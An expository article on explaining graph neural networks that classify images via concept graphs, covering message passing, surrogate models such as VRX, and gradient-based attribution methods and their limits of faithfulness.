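# Explaining graph neural networks over concept graphs: how much nodes and edges contribute, and what post-hoc attribution cannot show

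## Concept graphs, graph networks and what a contribution score claims

A concept graph describes an input, most often an image, as a handful of parts and the relations between them. Its nodes are concepts that a person could name, such as a wheel, a ladder or a patch of pigment, and its edges are relations such as relative position. A graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that takes a graph as its input, can then use the concept graph to classify the original input. Much earlier work on explaining image classifiers stopped at heatmaps, which mark the region that affected the output without naming what is in it. With a concept graph, researchers can attach a number to each concept and each relation and present it as that part's contribution to the decision. The meaning of that number depends on how the researcher computed it and which network it came from.

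### A fire engine as a graph

In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) use software to find four concepts in a photograph of a fire engine: the engine grill, the bumper, a wheel and the ladder. Each concept becomes a node, which starts with a vector of 2,048 numbers that an image network computes from the patch showing that concept. Edges run in both directions between every pair of nodes, making twelve in total. Each edge carries the horizontal and vertical positions of the two patches it joins, and a single trainable weight for how strongly the receiving concept depends on the sending one. The positions matter because most vehicles have wheels, so a wheel in the right place below a ladder is better evidence for a fire engine than a wheel alone. When Ge and colleagues score this graph, all four concepts and their relations count in favour of "fire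 engine".

*Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) uses "concept" in another sense common in work on GNNs, where a concept can be a recurring pattern in the network's node vectors rather than a part of the input.

### Message passing and the readout

A GNN starts from the node vectors and revises them in rounds, or layers. In each round every node receives a vector from each neighbour that has an edge pointing to it, combines what arrives, and updates its own vector with the result. In one equation:

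$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)},\ \bigoplus_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} c_{ji}\,\psi\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)},\mathbf{h}_j^{(l)},\mathbf{r}_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after $l$ rounds, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of nodes that send messages to $i$, and $\mathbf{r}_{ji}$ is the data on the edge from $j$ to $i$, such as positions. The function $\psi$ computes the message, and the coefficient $c_{ji}$, a single number, scales it. The aggregation operator $\bigoplus$ merges all incoming messages into one vector, and $\phi$ combines that vector with the node's previous state.

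*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) sorts the great majority of GNN layers into three families. Convolutional layers multiply each neighbour's vector by a fixed coefficient. Attentional layers compute that coefficient from the vectors of the two nodes the edge connects. General message-passing layers use those two vectors to compute the whole message, not just the coefficient. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) uses the same division and adds that more general layers are harder to train and need more computing resources.

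Builders of concept graphs have set the coefficient in several ways. *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) fixes it beforehand from medical knowledge. Ge and colleagues learn one coefficient per edge and class during training and use the same values for every image. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, which computes new coefficients for each image, all positive and summing to one over the edges that enter a node. *Visual Concept Reasoning Networks* (Kim, Kim and Bengio, 2020) also computes them for each image, but allows negative values.

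These coefficients are not contribution scores. A coefficient sets the weight of a message, but the message's effect on the output also depends on its content and on what later layers do with it. A large coefficient on a message close to zero changes almost nothing. A coefficient of zero does not always remove an edge's influence either. In the layer that Ge and colleagues use, the coefficient scales the sender's features but not the positions sent with them.

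The nodes of a graph have no natural order, so aggregation must give the same result whatever order the messages arrive in. Sums, means and maxima all satisfy this. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a mean discards the number of neighbours and a maximum discards everything except the largest value. The choice also affects any later attempt to score a neighbour, because removing one gives the others more weight under a mean but can have no effect under a maximum if its value was not the largest.

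Concept graphs are often fully connected, so each node receives information from every other node in a single round of message passing. After that round, the ladder node's vector already contains traces of the grill, the bumper and the wheel. A score for "the ladder" therefore has to refer to the node's initial vector, because its final vector is a mixture of several concepts.

The readout turns the final vectors into class scores. Hossain and colleagues average the node vectors and pass the average through one linear layer, which gives a probability for each class. Ge and colleagues instead concatenate all the final vectors. With four nodes of 32 numbers each and twelve edges of 5 numbers each, that makes 188 numbers for each class's graph. Unlike averaging, concatenation depends on order, so it works here only because each concept has a fixed slot. It also lets a relation affect the output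 both through the messages it carries and directly through its own vector in the readout.

### The GNN as classifier and the GNN as surrogate

Researchers put this machinery to two different uses, and they do not always keep them apart.

In Hossain and colleagues' system, the GNN is the classifier. A frozen image network supplies features for regions of a photograph, the concept graph gathers them, and the GNN's output is the system's answer, for example melanoma or harmless mole. There is no other prediction to explain. Kim and colleagues place a fully connected graph of 32 concept states inside each residual block, the repeating unit of their image classifier, so their graph is also part of the model that gives the label.

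The GNN of Ge and colleagues is a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the network being explained. Their targets are Xception and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers that had already been trained without any concept graph. A score computed inside the surrogate describes the surrogate, and applying it to Xception assumes that two networks which give the same answers give them for the same reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, list this as one of three assumptions that underlie the field's tests of explanations. They do not endorse it, and they cite a case in which researchers trained models to mimic another model's decisions and got different explanations from them.

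The fetal ultrasound work of Wang and colleagues falls somewhere between the two. They want to explain how a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual type of image classifier, recognises the standard views of a mid-pregnancy scan. Their graph for the abdominal view has the stomach bubble, the umbilical vein and the spine as its concepts, and a trained CNN supplies the node vectors. But the network they score is a separate classifier, a GNN trained to predict the class of the scan rather than to match the CNN's outputs. Its scores can show how the GNN uses features from the CNN, but not how the CNN's own last layers arrive at a label. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present some of the resulting pictures as explanations for MobileNetV2, a CNN.

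### Attribution, baselines and completeness

Post-hoc attribution scores each part of a trained model's input by how much it contributes to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this formally. For a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$.

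The baseline represents absence. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where the cause was missing, and that a network needs a reference input to represent that case. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text, and they advise checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero. Concept graphs have no equally obvious baseline. An absent ladder could be represented by a vector of zeros, an average vector, or a graph with only three nodes. An absent relation could be represented by a weight of zero or by no edge at all, and the scores can change with these choices.

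Many attribution methods aim for completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i^c(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x}),$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $R_i^c$ is the contribution of part $i$ to it, and $\bar{x}$ is the baseline. Completeness lets one speak of shares, since nothing goes missing and nothing counts twice. But it constrains only the total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. The output is 1. Integrated gradients, the method they propose, averages the function's slope along a straight line from baseline to input, and it assigns the whole 1 to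 the first number. A rival method from the theory of cost sharing gives each number one half. Both are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

These definitions apply whether the GNN is itself the classifier or a surrogate. Hossain and colleagues call their model intrinsically interpretable, but they obtain its importance scores by computing gradients on the trained network, which is post-hoc attribution by the definition above. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent interpretability as a claim until someone has verified it with the same tests used for any other model.

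### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on the distinction because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanation.

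This mistake is easy to make with the fire engine. A high score for the ladder matches what everyone knows about fire engines, so it would look just as convincing if the network actually relied on red paint. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails, and we learn little by just calling it "unfaithful".

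The GNN literature does not use "plausibility" and "faithfulness" uniformly. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) uses plausibility for agreement with a known pattern in the data, which is measured without human viewers. The same paper infers faithfulness from the fact that its contributions add up exactly to the model's score. That inference is reasonable for a network that computes its score by adding those contributions. When a post-hoc method is applied to some other network, contributions that add up to the score establish only completeness, and the example of the smaller of two numbers shows how much that leaves undetermined. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) measures faithfulness differently. It perturbs everything outside the explanation, which should leave the prediction unchanged, then perturbs the explanation itself, which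 should change the prediction, and combines the two results into one degree of faithfulness.

### Sensitivity, share and removal

Even a faithful score has to measure something specific, and "how much this concept contributes" can mean three things: how sensitive the output is to a small change in the concept, how much of the output the concept accounts for, or what the output would be without the concept.

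Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formula for future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The sensitivities are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds far more to the total in the second investment. But if the investor has put 100 into the first and 1 into the second, the first accounts for 105 of the total of 115 and the second for only 10. This reverses the ranking, though neither ranking is wrong. In this linear formula, removing an investment lowers the total by exactly its share. In neural networks, which are not linear, an input's share and the effect of removing it can also differ.

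A part can have zero sensitivity even when it accounts for the output's entire difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ its slope is zero, although the whole difference from the baseline is due to $x$, the only input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows a related failure in a regression task. Plain gradients consistently gave variables with linear effects a relevance of about one, although the effect of such a variable on a prediction depends on its value. The paper therefore concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for measuring individual effects.

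No formula can merge these answers into one number per part. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that a map with one score per input cannot satisfy both completeness and a weak requirement of local sensitivity. This is because a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and one constant term, and $D$ scores are too few to summarise $D + 1$ numbers.

Hossain and colleagues' importance score measures how sensitive the predicted class's probability is to a concept's starting vector. It is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes of that probability with respect to the vector. They describe the score as quantifying how much each concept contributes, but the scores need not add up to the output, so they are not shares of it. A score also cannot be negative, so it cannot show that a concept counted against the class.

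Removal seems the most concrete of the three questions. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025) applies it to a GNN by leaving out one node at a time and recording how the output changes. Ancona and colleagues define the simplest numerical version as $S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i=0]})$, the class score minus the score after setting part $i$ to zero. They warn that the result depends strongly on how many parts are removed at once; when they covered portions of a photograph with grey squares, the size of the squares changed which regions appeared important. Redundancy can cause this. If either of two concepts is enough for the class, removing just one doesn't change the output, but removing both does. Removing a relation can mean either structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, or message suppression, which keeps the edge and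 sets its message to zero.

### A two-concept example

An invented network, small enough to work out by hand, puts a relation into the picture. It has two concepts of strength $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ and one relation of weight $e = 1$, which runs from the second concept to the first. Its class score is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + e \cdot x_2 - 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 \cdot 1 - 1) = 1.$$

In terms of the message-passing equation, $x_2$ is the message and $e$ is the coefficient. The aggregation has only one message to sum. The update adds the result to the first node's own value, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, and the readout takes the first node's new value as the score. For example, $x_1$ could represent a ladder, $x_2$ a wheel and $e$ the relation between their positions.

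The class score is positive only when both concepts are present and the relation passes the message on, because a single concept of strength 1 can reach the threshold set by the subtracted 1 but not pass it. With both concepts and the relation at zero, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. Relative to this baseline, there is one unit of output to explain. The second concept and the relation enter the formula only as the product $e \cdot x_2$, so the output alone does not determine how much of that unit belongs to the concept and how much to the relation.

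## Building the concept graph and establishing whose decision it explains

Ge and colleagues' visual reasoning explanation system (VRX) finds the concepts typical of each class, looks for them in a new image, joins them into a graph, and trains the surrogate on such graphs. The contribution scores can cover only the parts of the image that the earlier steps kept, and they describe the original classifier only to the extent that the surrogate imitates it accurately.

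### Finding the concepts of a class

VRX takes most of its concept search from ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE needs a trained classifier and some images of one class; 50 per class were enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It cuts each image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 pieces) to capture objects, parts and textures. It then stretches each piece to the classifier's input size and records the classifier's internal activations for it. A clustering algorithm groups pieces with similar activations, and ACE discards those far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a concept.

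ACE ranks concepts by nudging each class image's internal representation towards the concept and counting how often the class score rises. VRX keeps only the top few concepts, four in its examples. A feature that lowers the class score will rarely rank high enough to get a node. Evidence against "fire engine" can then appear only indirectly, as a poor match to one of the fire engine's own concepts.

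Ge and colleagues found that when ACE was given only 50 ambulance images, most of its concepts came from the background. They therefore added a filter to VRX based on Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heatmap of the regions that affect a class score. VRX blacks out every pixel below a threshold on that heatmap before it looks for concepts. If a classifier recognises ambulances partly by the road and the filter removes the road, no node will represent it or receive a score for it, and the surrogate will have to reproduce the road's effect using wheels and bumpers. Classifiers often use things a person would not expect. For "basketball", Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. Grad-CAM might well keep the jerseys, since it uses the network's own gradients, but a threshold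 chosen to make the concepts look sensible could remove them.

Some superpixels will be meaningless or contain several things at once, which Ghorbani and colleagues accepted in exchange for fast segmentation. If one piece holds both the ladder and the red panel behind it, the later score for "ladder" covers both, and no attribution method can separate them. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) proposes clustering the network's activations to draw the segments, so that their borders follow distinctions the network makes. Stretching the pieces also changes the classifier's input, since a wheel that filled a small part of the photograph now fills the whole frame. ACE therefore works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and shape.

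The clusters tend to make sense to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six image segments with 99% accuracy for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These results support naming the nodes, but they do not show that the classifier relies on the same groupings.

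In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested that second question for methods that factorise activations into concepts instead of clustering them. They took images that a classifier had labelled correctly, rebuilt the activations from the extracted concepts alone, and passed them to the classifier's unchanged final layer. With concepts from CRAFT, one of these methods, accuracy on the "train" class fell from 100% to 40%. The concepts had kept most of the variation in the activations but lost much of the information the final layer uses. With FACE, which adds a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions, accuracy stayed at 100%. VRX has no such check on its concepts, and it trains a new network on top of them that can learn to compensate for what they leave out.

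### Matching patches and joining them into a graph

For a new image, VRX again cuts out patches, computes their activations, and measures the Euclidean distance from each patch to the average vector of each concept. Whether a concept counts as detected depends on a threshold for this distance. Ge and colleagues write that a patch is accepted when the distance is larger than the threshold, which would select the patches that resemble the concept least. He, Shen and colleagues (2024) build on VRX in *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* and give the rule as "less than", which must be what both groups intend.

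A loose threshold labels patches "ladder" when they show something else, and a strict one misses real ladders. Either way, the attribution method still assigns the node a score, and the mistake cannot be detected from that score. Systematic errors are worse than random ones. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies models that attach named concepts to an already trained network using imperfect automatic labels. It shows that the labels need not be accurate for the result to be faithful, as long as their errors are not systematically correlated with the network's features. The proof does not cover VRX, but it suggests a reason for concern, because VRX matches patches using the features of the network it explains. If that network confuses hose reels with wheels, VRX will tend to label hose reels as wheels consistently.

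When VRX does not detect a concept, it keeps the node and fills its vector with a small constant. The GNN therefore always receives a graph of the same size. The update rule shows what happens to such a node:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l+1)} = W_1\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)} W_3\big[\,e_{ji}^{c}\,W_2\mathbf{h}_j^{(l)}\ ;\ \mathbf{r}_{ji}^{(l)}\,\big]$$

The $W$s are trained matrices, $e_{ji}^{c}$ is the trained dependency weight from concept $j$ to concept $i$ for class $c$, and the square brackets join the weighted features and the edge's position data end to end. After one round of message passing, the node for an absent ladder holds messages from its neighbours, like every other node. Its final vector can affect the prediction, so a method that scores final vectors can assign importance to a ladder that is not in the picture.

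The graph connects every concept to every other so that no important connection is left out. But the only relation it records is position, as four image coordinates. Moving a whole fire engine to the left changes all four, even though its parts keep the same arrangement. The surrogate can learn to compare the coordinates with each other, or it can learn that fire engines usually appear in the middle of the image. A relation score would look the same in both cases. The dependency weight is also fixed for each class, so it cannot reflect anything unusual about one image.

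The way a graph is built affects a network's accuracy. *Visual graphs for image classification* (Ibba, 2026) kept a three-layer graph network fixed, varied the method for turning images into graphs, and found that the graph's structure affected performance. Contribution scores are probably at least as sensitive to that structure, since they depend on how the network uses each part of the graph as well as on its final answer.

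### Training the surrogate

VRX builds one graph for each candidate class. A photograph of a fire engine becomes a fire engine graph, an ambulance graph and a school bus graph, each built from the patches that best match that class's concepts. A single GNN processes all the graphs, and one linear layer turns the joined results into a score for each class. This design can be used to answer questions such as "why not ambulance?". Those answers are less well supported than answers about the correct class, because the ambulance concepts came only from images of ambulances.

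Ge and colleagues train the surrogate on the classifier's outputs, a technique called distillation. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \big\lVert\, \sigma(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{h})) - \sigma(\mathcal{F}(I)) \,\big\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathcal{F}(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, $\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{h})$ is the surrogate's output for the set of graphs $\mathbf{h}$ made from that image, and $\sigma$ normalises both. The loss adds up the absolute differences over all classes of interest, and it reaches zero only when the two normalised outputs are identical. For each class, Ge and colleagues used 400 images for training and 900 for testing. During training they also masked out one detected concept at random, so that the surrogate had to follow the classifier's response to incomplete images as well.

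A well-trained surrogate should copy the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In one example, Xception classifies a fire engine as an ambulance, and so does the surrogate. Agreement on an error is better evidence of imitation than agreement on a correct answer, which two networks could reach because both are good at the task.

The surrogate takes its node vectors from the classifier's activations but replaces the way the classifier combines them. Xception processes the photograph as a whole, not as four stretched patches with a list of coordinates. The dependency weights, which Ge and colleagues present as showing how concepts depend on each other, are parameters of the surrogate and have no counterpart in Xception.

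### Equal outputs and equal reasoning

Suppose that every fire engine in the training photographs shows both a ladder and a grill. On complete images, a surrogate that uses only the grill could perfectly imitate a classifier that uses only the ladder. Masking exposes the difference. When the ladder is covered, the classifier changes its answer but the surrogate does not, so the loss rises and training pushes the surrogate towards the ladder.

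A surrogate can match the classifier when concepts are masked one at a time and still disagree with it on other inputs. For example, the classifier might output "fire engine" when it detects a ladder or a grill, while the surrogate does so when it detects any two of ladder, grill and wheel.

| Concepts visible | Classifier: ladder or grill | Surrogate: any two of three |
|---|---|---|
| All three | yes | yes |
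| Grill and wheel | yes | yes |
| Ladder and wheel | yes | yes |
| Ladder and grill | yes | yes |
| Wheel only | no | no |
| None | no | no |
| Ladder only | yes | no |
| Grill only | yes | no |

The classifier and the surrogate agree on complete fire engines, on fire engines with any one concept masked, and on other vehicles that share only the wheel. But the classifier's rule doesn't use the wheel, while in the surrogate's rule the wheel counts as much as the ladder. Only images with two concepts masked would show this difference. Masking also does little to hide features that all the patches share, such as red paint, which remains visible whichever single concept is covered.

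The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a finite set of points from surrogates that provably match it on every input in a domain. VRX belongs to the first group, and the example above shows how much such a surrogate can differ from the model on inputs outside that set.

Direct evidence on this comes from language models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how well one model's confidence predicted another's, then removed one sentence at a time and measured how well the resulting changes in confidence matched. For a typical pair, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the changes in its confidence accounted for only 45% of the variation in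 the other's changes. The 45% fell to 17% when they removed single words instead of sentences. The models' attention patterns agreed closely, but one model's attention was almost no help in predicting which sentences mattered to another model's answers.

Part of that gap arises because models that usually answer correctly will agree with each other for that reason alone. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappeared, and for questions that both models answered correctly it reversed. So explanations do not always agree less than outputs do, but overall agreement on outputs is a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Correct answers will also inflate output agreement in VRX, where both networks label most fire engines correctly. A distilled surrogate might match the original network's reasons more closely than these models match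 each other's, since they process text and none was trained to imitate another. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on reasons directly. VRX's masked images could be used to compare the change in Xception's output with the change in the surrogate's for each masked concept.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. It examined tests that train a small network to predict an image classifier's output from concepts. One such network agreed with the classifier's top class 97.6% of the time when the concepts were random directions with no meaning, but only 9% of the time when they came from the classifier's own final layer and were therefore exactly right. A flexible surrogate can recover the classifier's output from almost any set of vectors, so its agreement with the classifier is not evidence about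 the concepts. VRX's surrogate has three trained graph layers and a trained linear layer, so the obvious control would be to train it on random patches and measure how much agreement falls.

Kumar and Ahuja prefer a surrogate that needs no training and only adds up the concepts, weighted by their stated importance. They applied it to seven concept discovery methods. One method matched the classifier's top class for 99.7% of images but, on average, assigned 38% of the probability to different classes than the classifier did. None of the seven was faithful by this test, and even the best misplaced about 20%. The standard is demanding because the surrogate must match all the classifier's outputs, including those for classes that a concept was never meant to describe. VRX was not among the seven, but its loss compares every class of interest, which avoids the weakness of checking only the top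 one.

Recent systems measure how well their surrogates fit under perturbation. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) alters superpixels in medical images, trains a local surrogate to predict how the confidence in each concept shifts, and treats a good fit as evidence that the explanation is locally reliable. This is a better test than agreement on unaltered images, but it covers only the detection of concepts, not the further step to a class decision. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports regression tasks in which linear surrogates closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A small average error can hide the cases in which the network does something the surrogate cannot.

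### Repairing misclassified images

Ge and colleagues also test their explanations on the original classifier, which is necessary for any argument about its reasoning. For the fire engine that Xception misclassified as an ambulance, VRX gave the wheel region a negative score for "fire engine". When Ge and colleagues replaced that region with a high-scoring wheel patch from another fire engine, Xception classified the image correctly. Random patches in the same place did not correct the error, and neither did replacing the grill or the bumper with equally good ones. They then extended the test to 119 misclassified images.

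| Change to the images | Still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Bad concepts replaced with random patches | 117 |
| Good concepts exchanged for other good ones | 115 |
| Correction guided by VRX | 5 |

The very large difference shows that the guided edits change what Xception predicts. The two controls, random patches and exchanged patches, rule out that just any disturbance of the blamed region, or just any pasted piece of the right vehicle, would correct Xception's prediction.

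Neither control shows that VRX had found the cause of the error. A guided edit removes a patch that fits the class badly and inserts one that is typical of the class. The random patches also removed the bad one but repaired only 2 of 119 images, so most of the effect must depend on what the edit inserts. Exchanging good concepts doesn't show whether VRX had found the cause, because it replaces strong evidence with equally strong evidence and so adds almost nothing. In more than 30% of the images a concept was missing altogether, and there a repair presumably consisted mostly of adding one.

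Patches alone can be enough for a classifier to identify a class. Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image and ran the result through Inception-V3, another image classifier. It labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Adding a good wheel patch to a misclassified image of a fire engine might therefore correct the prediction, whatever had caused the mistake. A useful control would paste the same patch over a part of the image that VRX scores as neutral. Another would choose the patch to replace by its distance from the average concept vector alone, without any GNN. If this second method worked equally well, the contribution scores would have added nothing to the matching step.

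When Inception-V3 recognises a class from the scattered pieces in a collage, it does not need their normal arrangement. A surrogate that receives coordinates can still learn to use them because they help to predict the answer. Its relation scores would then describe how the surrogate uses position, not how Inception-V3 does. The repair experiment cannot rule this out, since Ge and colleagues attribute 108 of the 119 errors to concepts and structure together and only 6 to structure alone.

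Ge and colleagues tested structure more directly by moving a fire engine's wheels into the sky, and the scores for the wheels' relations to the other concepts fell. But positions are an input to the surrogate, so its relation scores should change when the wheels move. The result is evidence about Xception only if Xception's own output is also shown to depend on where the wheels are. Deleting patches gives clearer evidence about Xception. When they removed a patch with a high score for "ambulance" from a misclassified fire engine, Xception's probability for "ambulance" fell and its probability for "fire engine" rose, although nothing had been added to the picture.

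### The vehicle-pose experiment

In another experiment, Ge and colleagues deliberately built a fault into the classifier by giving each class a different single pose in the training images. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on photographs of toy buses, military vehicles and tanks on a turntable, with 1,000 images per class. Accuracy was 50% on a test set that included every pose for every class. For a typical error, a military vehicle labelled as a tank, VRX gave most concepts positive scores for the correct class and most relations negative scores. Ge and colleagues concluded that the network had trouble with the spatial structure and needed more varied poses.

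They then added 450 images of military vehicles to the training set. Accuracy rose to 60% when there were 150 images in each of the three poses, but stayed at 50% when all 450 were in the original pose. The amount of data alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and the diagnosis led to a remedy that worked.

This is weak evidence for the scores, though. The researchers knew about the missing poses because they had left them out, and anyone who looked at the training images would have suggested the same remedy. Adding the test poses to the training set should help whether or not the relation scores are right. A new pose also changes the concept patches as well as the positions of the parts, because a wheel looks different from the front than from the side. Testing the split between concepts and relations would require a second classifier with a fault in its concepts and normal structure,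 to see whether VRX can distinguish that fault from the first classifier's.

### Graph networks trained on labels

The points above apply to a surrogate GNN trained to copy the image classifier. If a GNN is trained on the correct labels instead, training pushes it towards a different answer wherever the classifier is wrong, so its scores explain only the GNN. The fetal ultrasound classifier of Wang and colleagues uses GNNs trained this way, and they report different accuracies for the image networks and for the GNNs built on them.

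He and colleagues use both kinds of training in one system. They first train a GNN to imitate the classifier, as VRX does, and show the resulting class graphs to a person, who can replace concepts and add or delete relations. They tested this on 30 classes of mostly military objects. Although they recommend the Grad-CAM filter, one of the top concepts for an aircraft carrier was a piece of background, which the person replaced with the ship's island. They then train a new GNN on the edited graphs using the correct labels, and distil it back into the image network. Accuracy on the three edited classes rose from 69% to 74%, from 71% to 76% and from 59% to 66%. The same procedure without the edits did not improve accuracy. With 70 test images per class, each gain is about four or five images.

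He and colleagues take this to mean that the person's reasoning has been transferred to the image network. The accuracies show that the edits helped, but not that the retrained network now relies on the ship's island. The network learned from the GNN's outputs and the labels, and it could have matched them in some other way.

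## Scoring concepts with gradients

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, also gives the slope of a class score with respect to every number in every concept's vector. One backward pass yields all the slopes, so using them as a starting point for contribution scores takes little computation. Ge and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues all use these slopes, but they multiply them by different quantities and take them at different layers, which changes what the scores mean.

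### Gradient magnitude and gradient times input

Hossain and colleagues use the slopes alone. The importance of concept $v$ for the predicted class $c$ is

$$S(v,c) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial \mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability of the class and $\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$ is the concept's initial vector. This gradient magnitude needs no baseline, but it has no sign and is not complete.

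The gradient score also takes no direct account of how strongly a concept is present. If a linear layer on the averaged node vectors replaced the attention network, all concepts would have identical slopes. Hossain and colleagues remark that all concepts would then contribute identically, but the class score would be an average of terms $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_v$, one per concept, and a single strong concept could account for most of it. An absent concept, which has a vector of zeros in their system, can still have a steep slope. In PH2, a set of 200 skin images, an image contains two of the ten concepts on average, but the explanation shows the three with the highest scores. For some images, at least one of those three must be a concept that the system did not find.

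With two classes, as in all of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the slope of the predicted probability contains the factor $\hat{y}_c(1-\hat{y}_c)$. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.003 when it is 99.7% confident, as in one of their melanoma examples. It is the same for every concept in an image, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it means that raw scores from different images are not comparable. Hossain and colleagues rescale the top three scores to add up to one. A score of 0.66 for a concept on the border of a mole therefore means that the concept accounts for two thirds of the total sensitivity of those three concepts, not two thirds of the evidence for the diagnosis.

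Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value it belongs to and adds up the products over the concept's vector:

$$a_v = \sum_k h_{v,k}^{(0)}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{v,k}^{(0)}}$$

Gradient times input can be negative, so it can show that a concept counted against the class. The user doesn't choose a baseline, but the formula implicitly uses zero, because it extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line back to zero. If the network is linear between zero and the input, the products add up to the change in output. Otherwise, their sum can be too high or too low.

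In the two-concept network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + e\cdot x_2 - 1)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = e = 1$, both slopes are 1, so gradient times input gives each concept a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, although $y = 1$, because the slope at full strength does not reflect the threshold below which the concepts have no effect on the output.

A concept vector can have thousands of entries, and how a researcher combines their scores matters too. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025) keeps a separate score for each feature of each node, which is of little use when the features are unnamed outputs of an image network. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) add up the absolute values of the scores for each atom in *WOMBAT*, a collection of molecule-classifying GNNs whose weights they set by hand. If two entries contribute 3 and −2, the signed sum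 is 1 and the absolute sum is 5. Only the signed sum preserves the direction and, for a complete method, the total.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

To score each concept, a program moves all the concept vectors together from the baseline to their actual values in small steps, computes the gradients at each step, and multiplies their average by the distance travelled. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into these two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. A concept that equals its baseline scores zero, whatever its gradients are.

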